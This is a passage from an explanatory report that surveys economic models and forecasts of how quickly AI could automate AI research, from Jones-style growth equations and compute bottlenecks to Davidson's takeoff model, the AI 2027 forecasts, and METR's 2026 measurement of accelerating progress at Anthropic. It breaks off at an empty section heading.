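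Even a good estimate of r from the past might not hold in the future. Software on a given set of chips cannot improve forever, so r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability. It estimates that a human brain does about 10^24 calculations between birth and adulthood, whereas the largest AI training runs used nearly a hundred times as many by 2025. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, its software would have a lot of room to improve. r is more likely to be above 1 if AI takes over the research soon, because human researchers will have used up fewer of the available ideas by then.

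### Computing power for experiments

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research also needs chips for experiments. Most estimates of r come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments.

How much a fixed stock of chips slows the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, just as extra drivers can't deliver more goods without extra lorries. Between zero and 1, extra researchers help for a while, but output approaches a ceiling. At 1 or more, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of chips for experiments.

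A standard formula shows how large the difference is. If L is the amount of researchers' work, K is the number of experiments and σ is the elasticity, then

research effort = (K^ρ/2 + L^ρ/2)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here researchers and experiments matter equally at the start. The table shows how much total research effort rises as the number of researchers grows and experiments stay fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many researchers |
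|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out two conditions for an explosion. Researchers must be able to replace research compute easily enough, and AI must improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in two ways, and Tadepalli reports both results. Counting all the computing power that companies use for research gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Counting experiments at the scale of the largest current models instead gives −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate implies that a shortage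 of chips would slow AI's self-improvement without stopping it, while the second implies that a billion AI researchers would achieve little more than a thousand would.

Much depends on whether experiments have to get bigger as models improve. If a full-scale experiment takes up 1 per cent of a company's research chips for a month, the company can run 1,200 a year. That limit stays the same, however many AI researchers the company has, if developers use each gain in efficiency to train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. But if experiments on models of a fixed ability are informative enough, doubling efficiency halves the computation each one needs. The number of experiments then doubles along with the number of researchers, and the elasticity hardly matters.

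Forethought gives several reasons to expect smaller experiments to be enough. The performance of AI models often follows regular curves as they get larger, so researchers can test an idea on small models and extend the curve to predict how larger ones would perform. OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers with plenty of time could also choose the most informative experiments, check them for mistakes before running them, stop each one as soon as its result was clear, and analyse the results more thoroughly. They could focus on improvements that need little computation, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. They might also develop kinds of AI that need much less training.

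These replies are plausible, but Gundlach's results weaken the argument for small experiments. An innovation that saves a lot of computation in a large model may save very little in a small one, so a small experiment could miss it. Researchers can get around this only if the benefit grows predictably with scale. Better planning also has limits when the main problem is that nobody knows what a large model will do until someone trains it. Forethought itself considers the chip shortage serious enough to halve its estimate of r.

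The evidence doesn't yet settle whether an explosion is possible. In Whitfill and Wu's work, the answer depends on which of two ways they measure the same kind of input. Past data cannot easily separate the effects of chips and researchers, so Ho and Whitfill call for experiments. For example, an AI company could give some research teams much less computing power than others and compare how much they discover.

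### Training time and the length of each cycle

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a better training method makes AI systems that do research more capable only after someone has trained a new model with it, which can take months. If every cycle included a three-month training run, progress could not keep speeding up as the equation describes.

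Forethought replies that developers can use better software to shorten training runs. If efficiency rises fourfold between one model and the next, developers could use one doubling to halve the length of the next run and the other to make the model better. Runs that began at four months would then shrink to two months, one month and two weeks with each new model. Progress could keep accelerating, though half of the doublings in efficiency would go into saving time.

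Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by training it a little further on a particular kind of task or changing its instructions and the software around it. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in a particular field as much as five times more training computation would. These changes can take far less time than a full training run, but Ord expects them to reach their limits quickly if the model itself stays the same.

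Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which describes Solomonoff's example, also works out what happens when improvements arrive in separate steps. Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. It ranges from seconds for a change in the software around a model to months for a new training method and decades for a new way of manufacturing chips. Generation time differs from doubling time because one trip round the loop may bring many doublings or only part of one.

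In the usual growth equation, any value of r above 1 leads to infinite growth by a certain date. Ord shows that this result depends on assuming that improvement is continuous. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the improvements become. Growth can reach infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero so fast that their sum is finite, as in Solomonoff's example. The sum of the improvements must also grow without limit.

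Ord's correction makes a true mathematical explosion unlikely, but it does not rule out a fast transition. For example, software that doubles in the first cycle, quadruples in the second and improves sixteenfold in the third is growing faster than any exponential, even if every cycle takes the same time. Ord thinks we should normally expect this intermediate growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, from a feedback loop whose gains keep increasing.

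If each cycle instead brings the same percentage gain, growth accelerates only while cycles are getting shorter. Ord considers this quite plausible. In his scenario, progress starts at the pace that human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI shortens each cycle. Once cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as the software approaches its limits. Because the acceleration is temporary, a model that fits that stage well would fail afterwards.

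If software doubles every six months today, a tenfold speed-up would mean twenty doublings a year. With a minimum cycle of one month, each cycle would have to bring about 1.7 doublings, slightly more than a threefold improvement. With a minimum of three months, each would have to bring five doublings, or a 32-fold improvement. Long training runs therefore make a fast transition harder, but very large gains from each run could compensate.

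Ord also warns against reading too much into short-term measurements. If software improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, its growth would be speeding up, but it would never reach infinity, even if the pattern continued forever. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the whole path, including parts nobody has observed. A measured r above 1 is evidence that progress will accelerate over the range the data cover, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen after the software has improved another thousandfold.

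### Two conditions instead of one

The basic equation treats doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to making each one twice as good. Tadepalli objects that this cannot be right for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. More copies of a weak researcher do not help with a task that none of them can do.

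Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computation on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Each has its own returns parameter, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The 1.07 in the tables above is the returns parameter for efficiency.

For capability, the parameter describes how quickly AI removes the human bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, halving the human share of the work doubles the highest possible speed. Tadepalli assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with another, so halving the human share raises that speed nearly sixfold.

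Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share is shrinking from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more training computation. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Better software alone would then halve the human share about 1.7 times a year, which gives a capability parameter of about 3.5 (range 0.6 to 8.2).

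This estimate is uncertain. The figure of 60 per cent depends on only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last for months. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than an hour, each doubling of the time horizon removes only about 30 per cent of the remaining human work. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Nobody has measured how well one research task can substitute for another, so Tadepalli borrows a value from models of the wider economy.

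To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, AI gained new abilities fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly, and the reverse happened in 7 per cent. Tadepalli does not treat the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose the input ranges. He considers it a more robust result that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove about 45 per cent of the uncertainty over whether an explosion happens, more than everything else in the model combined.

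Tadepalli's model could overstate the chance of an explosion because it leaves out experiments. A shortage of chips for testing ideas could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. The model could also understate the chance, because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at a task it could already do. Some forecasters expect such superhuman judgement to drive much of the acceleration.

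An explosion in these simulations can also be slow, because it requires only that growth keeps accelerating. If r equals Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months, then in the basic equation progress takes about seventeen years to become ten times faster than at the handover. If r were instead 2.21, the top of the simulations' 95 per cent range for the smaller of the two parameters, the same rise would take a little over two years. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the seventeen years would fall to about three years, and the two years to about four and a half months.

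## Simulations that put the transition in months or years

The growth equation applies once AI does all of AI research, and most uses of it hold the stock of chips fixed. A simulation can begin years earlier, when AI does only part of the work and companies are still buying more chips. In each short time step, the computer calculates how much research AI can do, how much money goes into it and how far the software improves, then uses the results in the next step.

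Researchers can also run a simulation without knowing the exact value of each input. In a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from a range the model's designers find plausible. The results form a spread of durations. This spread depends entirely on the designers' ranges and equations, so it doesn't account for the chance that the equations are wrong.

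### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson built such a model for the *Takeoff speeds report* to estimate its main measure, the time it takes AI to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate 100 per cent. In a summary on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson treats this time as a distance divided by a speed.

The distance is the extra effective compute that developers need to get from AI that can do a fifth of the tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess, based on thin evidence, was 10,000 times as much, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a gap of about 100,000 times. Human brains suggest a much smaller gap. A brain that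 is 10 per cent bigger goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as big might add 120 points, though the pattern may not hold that far. But this comparison doesn't account for how uneven AI's abilities are. AI might automate a fifth of all work by being very good at a few things, long before it could do the rest.

The speed is how quickly effective compute grows in the largest training run:

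effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" when AI could automate about 6 per cent of tasks. The largest training run would then use a rapidly growing share of the world's chips. Its effective compute would at first grow about fivefold a year, then about 2.5-fold a year once that share reached its limit.

Finally, AI's own work speeds things up. If AI automates a share x of research tasks, the amount of research rises by a factor between

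1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

In Davidson's model, research becomes two to eight times as productive when AI does half the tasks. Productivity at least doubles because people move to the tasks that remain. Any further gain depends on how many AI systems are running, because extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage of human work. Amdahl's law allows no such substitution, so under it, automating half the work could at most double productivity.

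The estimate changed a lot as Davidson added these pieces.

| What the calculation includes | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Rising investment, rough calculation | 8 years |
| Rising investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI's contribution to research and the economy as well | 5 years |
| Uncertainty about every input (median of 10,000 runs) | 3 years |

Allowing for uncertainty shortened the median transition for two reasons. Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy, which removed many of the widest gaps. Some of the remaining runs made AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up its own development when the measured transition began.

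A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. Between a fifth and a half took less than two years. When Davidson counted only tasks in software and hardware research, the median rose to 4.3 years and fewer than a fifth of the runs took less than two years. AI reaches 20 per cent of these tasks sooner, so the measured period starts earlier.

The most important input was the amount of computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median was 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms. With a median of about 10^31 instead, the typical transition took 1.7 years. If such AI takes little computation to train, the gap cannot be very wide, and companies can cross much of it by using more of the world's existing chips. Many of the transitions shorter than a year happened through a burst of spending as well as through AI improving itself.

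In the simulations, the median doubling time for software was 2.9 years a decade before full automation. Two years before, the median was 1.2 years, and one year before, it was 0.2 years. If these medians formed a single path, software progress would go from double to ten times its earlier rate in about a year, with no jump.

Davidson adjusted the results by judgement, mainly because the model leaves out data gathering and delays in putting AI to use. The adjusted median was still three years, but very short and very long transitions both became more likely. Davidson also expected the next step, from AI that matches professionals to superintelligence, to take less than a year.

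The model's inputs are now out of date. Davidson cautiously assumed that software for training such AI was doubling every 2.5 years, but Forethought later estimated a doubling time of about six months for AI software. AI Futures Project notes that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson assumed, and that newer data bring the model's date for human-level AI forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The three-year figure, forecast in 2023, would probably be shorter with today's numbers.

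### How much progress fits into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, models the period after AI can do all of AI research, which the 2023 model mostly does not cover. It holds the supply of chips fixed.

The simulation has three main inputs: how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research (2 to 32 times), the returns parameter r (0.4 to 3.6), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits (6 to 16 factors of ten). The paper concludes that the explosion would probably (about 60 per cent) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. It gives about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would fit into that time.

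The second figure is so much lower because, at a tenfold gain for each year of progress, ten years' worth takes about 33 doublings of software, while three years' worth takes about 10. If software doubled every six months before the handover, it would have to improve about 5 times as fast on average to make three years' worth of progress within a year, and about 17 times as fast to make ten years' worth. An initial speed-up of 8, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, is enough for three years' worth even if progress never accelerates further. Ten years' worth needs either a much larger initial speed-up or strong acceleration. It also needs a ten-billion-fold improvement, which is impossible if software can improve only a millionfold before reaching its limit.

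That limit is the least certain of the inputs. One of the researchers estimated it by asking various people how software might become more efficient than the human brain, and how large they guessed the gains would be. Replying to readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the researcher accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than the simulation allowed. A wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely, but should change the chance of three years' worth of progress less, because even the nearest limit in the range allows that much.

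### A century of human research in one year

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a different method in *Takeoff Forecast*, which they wrote to support *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They started with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and more cheaply. They then estimated how long people would need to reach each later milestone without AI's help, and how much AI would speed them up.

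| Starting milestone | Human research needed to reach the next one (median) | Speed of software progress compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, or none if the coder can already do all the research | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best person | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than any person | 95 years | 250 times |
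| Superintelligence, far better than people at everything | – | 2,000 times |

If the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 times by equal percentages over the first gap, the four years of human research in that gap take about five months. The later gaps require much more research, but AI speeds it up much more. The three gaps together contain 118 years of human research, and the median forecast for completing all of it is about one year. The forecast assumes that nobody adds computing power for training.

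Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the first superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times as fast but overall software progress only about 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

The median is one year, but the 80 per cent interval runs from about three months to more than seventy years. Most of that width comes from the last two gaps, where nobody has any experience to go on. For the final gap, the interval for human research alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added in a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

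### Errors in the AI 2027 models

Critics mostly examined the companion paper, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. One version extended METR's time horizons by assuming that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Critics pointed out that the curve therefore reaches infinity on the same date whether it starts from tasks of fifteen minutes or of a nanosecond. They also found little evidence for choosing this curve over others that grow faster than an exponential.

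AI Futures Project defends the general shape of the curve by arguing that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an unlimited time horizon. If such systems will exist one day, the trend must eventually shoot upwards. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the curve will bend or support the figure of 10 per cent. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after earlier feedback, which made the forecast noticeably but not greatly later.

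The project later reported two more serious mistakes. The timelines model had assumed, without anyone noticing, that software never gets harder to improve, so if AI doubled the amount of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. A programming bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Correcting both errors and estimating AI's early help more cautiously pushed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later.

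### Research taste

In December 2025 the project replaced both forecasts with a single model. It starts the transition at an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff but doesn't have to be as fast or cheap as the earlier superhuman coder. Once AI does the coding, progress depends mainly on computing power for experiments and on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. With better taste, a company learns more from each experiment, so its software can keep improving even when it can't run more experiments than before.

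A reader who had discussed the model with its developers set out its equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In simplified form,

growth rate of S = c × T × X × S^(−β)

S is the efficiency of the software, T is research taste, X is the number of useful experiments and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Taste improves along with the AI, roughly in proportion to S^m when the supply of chips is fixed. If only taste and software change, the growth rate is therefore proportional to S^(m − β). Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, which corresponds to the condition in the basic equation that λ is larger than β.

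With Lifland's median inputs (m = 0.248 and β = 0.315), each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by about 19 per cent, but the next doubling needs about 24 per cent more research effort, so better taste alone is not quite enough to keep progress accelerating. AI Futures Project calculates that each successive doubling of AI's contribution would take 20 per cent longer than the one before, whereas in the AI 2027 forecast each took about 30 per cent less time. This difference is the main reason the new model predicts a slower transition. Even so, better taste alone produced acceleration in 38 per cent of the simulations.

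The new model also lets the supply of chips grow, which makes extreme results less common. When taste alone isn't enough, extra chips can still get AI to superintelligence within several years. With Lifland's inputs, the median time from automated coder to superintelligence is five years, but it is less than a year in 26 per cent of simulations and less than three years in 43 per cent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a faster transition than this. Lifland raised the two probabilities to 30 and 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. AI researchers might also choose projects that need fewer experiments. Lifland's median is two years and Kokotajlo's is 1.5, according to the comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Whether the typical transition meets the two-year standard therefore depends on adjustments that the model doesn't make.

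In the simulations, transitions that start sooner also tend to be faster, because the same inputs make AI more useful before and after it automates coding. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if the last breakthrough comes late, companies will have built up far more chips by then, which could make the transition extremely fast.

### Objections to the new model

Much depends on how quickly taste improves, which researchers have barely measured. The model assumes that one researcher in a thousand has enough taste to get 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. It also assumes that AI taste keeps improving on the same scale, far beyond any human's. The reader who summarised the equations noted that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's, and had no idea whether this was possible.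 A survey of twelve people gave some support to the scale within the human range, but it provides no evidence about taste above that range.

The same reader thought the model might also overstate how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows research. Its estimates of this effect come from questions about human researchers, and a superhuman researcher might learn as much from far less computation.

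METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to the use of time horizons. Changing one input, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, moves the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this input, and prefers direct measurements of how much AI speeds up work. Its simpler model treats coding and taste as one skill and doesn't predict how long the transition will take.

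The disputed input also affects duration. In one reader's test, a small change to it lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers replied that most of the increase was probably due to the transition starting later, when the supply of chips in the model is growing more slowly. Delaying the start by the same amount with a different input gave about the same duration. By mid-2026 the project had revised the model, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes both its modelling and its evidence as noticeably better.

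### How far the models agree

The models measure different stretches of the transition, so their durations are not directly comparable.

| Model | Start | End | Median duration | Most sensitive input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff speeds report*, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% | 3 years | Computation needed to train AI that can do every task |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 2025 | AI does all AI research | None: it counts progress within a year | None: about 60% chance of three years' progress in one | No published ranking here; the limits of software cap the largest gains |
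| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 1 year | Human research needed for the last two steps |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 5 years (the forecasters' own medians: 1.5 and 2) | How quickly research taste improves |

All four make a transition of a few years or less look plausible, but they share assumptions, so they are not independent evidence. The 2023 model and the December 2025 model both use Jones's growth equation, and Forethought's paper relies on the same returns parameter. The AI 2027 forecast is less formal, but it also converts faster research directly into faster progress. If Jones's equation badly understates how much research depends on chips for experiments, several of the models will be wrong in the same direction.

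The people behind the models overlap as well. Davidson worked on two of them, and Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the other two after giving Davidson feedback on the first. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky also commented on that report. The models therefore come out of a long discussion among people who know each other's work, though they disagree about a great deal.

None of the models handles data well. Davidson's leaves data out, and the December 2025 model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. The forecasts also leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and Jurkovic state that their forecast assumes no such slowdown, no wars and no serious disruption to supplies. Davidson made no adjustment for an unusually large effort to delay AI out of caution.

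The models are also poor evidence that the transition will be smooth, because smoothness is one of their assumptions. In Davidson's model, for example, AI's abilities rise continuously with effective compute, so no run can contain a sudden leap in ability from a single discovery. Davidson considered that possibility separately and gave about a 6 per cent chance that AI would, around human level, make a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

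The two forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland's group differ more because of their structure than because of new data. Kokotajlo trusts the December 2025 model more for when the transition starts than for how long it lasts, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than better estimates of the inputs. To forecast the starting date, Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from regular, high-quality studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, but no such series was available at the end of 2025.

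## Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research

All these forecasts depend on guesses about how much AI helps the people who develop it. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure this directly. Labour uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. It is easy to confuse with the progress speed-up, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before. Suppose a researcher used to spend ten days writing code and then thirty days waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI cuts the coding to one day, the labour uplift is ten, but the project takes 31 days instead of 40, so progress is only about 1.3 times as fast.

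### Trials with experienced programmers

METR first measured labour uplift in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in established software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

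Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the results of the trial, in which tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. The developers had expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40 per cent.

METR examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and the developers' limited experience with AI tools. The slowdown persisted across its analyses. But the sixteen developers knew their own code very well, and they probably had less to gain from an AI assistant than most programmers. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. The developers also overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of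 about 1.5, which may be the more lasting finding.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that the results had become unreliable. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less time, and that interval also included zero.

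METR thought these figures understated the real gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. When a developer ran several AI agents at once, it was hard to tell how long each task had taken. Trials like this get harder to run as AI improves, because they need people who are willing to work without it.

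### Trends in test scores

Another approach is to ask whether AI itself is improving faster, whatever the reason. A single test is not much use for this. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 later scored 86.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise any further even if the models keep improving.

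Researchers get around this by combining many tests into one index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examined four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

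On these scales, a straight line means a steady pace of improvement. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and compared them using cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated. A curve that bends to follow random noise usually does badly on this test, because the pattern in the noise doesn't continue.

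Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. A pair of straight lines fit them best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. However, Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

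Cross-validation is good evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence about what happens next. Several accelerating curves were almost equally accurate six months ahead, yet their forecasts for the next three years can differ enormously. For example, a pair of straight lines implies steady progress at a new pace, while a hyperbola implies explosive progress.

The study also doesn't identify AI's own work as the cause of the acceleration. The acceleration began around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, and several other things changed in the same few months, including how much computation models used to answer a question. A new method that people invented can accelerate progress just as a feedback loop can. The three measures also lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have worked hardest to improve their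 models.

The next apparent acceleration came in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own index, it was 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed explanations that didn't involve a feedback loop. One model might be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might have just caught up. It might also have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, and a company can't repeat such an increase every few months. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the old trend.

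### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining the company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports their findings. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

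The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. An index of this kind gives every model a level of ability and every test a level of difficulty. In the mathematics index from Epoch's April study, for example, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model has a one-half chance of answering correctly. Fitting these values to all the scores at once makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

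*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, reports that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few of these tests overlap with Epoch's, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with the public index. Anthropic measures acceleration by fitting a line with one bend to the scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. Most of the tests are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain, and the same problem probably affects stronger models.

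METR estimates that since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

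Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this pattern no longer fits once the internal models are included.

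When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4, so a year brings about 17 months of progress at the old rate instead of 23. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The first explanation is similar to Todd's point that a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting ideas others have already proved, but only until it catches up.

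METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If that share applies to the increase in pace, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by Garicano and Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings can be true, because a company can spend more on researchers and experiments without increasing its training compute any faster. But they leave AI's share very uncertain.

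People still run the research. Employees told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own.

The figure could also be wrong for reasons that no confidence interval covers. AECI measures tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR worries "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. Infobae notes that the estimate may instead prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

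Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought the trade-off was right. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Even the full report might not have settled the matter, since researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

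Anthropic's public reports were more cautious than its private ones. In August, it said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July, though METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

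The whole pattern is hard to explain without some real acceleration, but the public evidence for a factor of 2 rather than 1.4 is much weaker and depends largely on trusting METR's judgement.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

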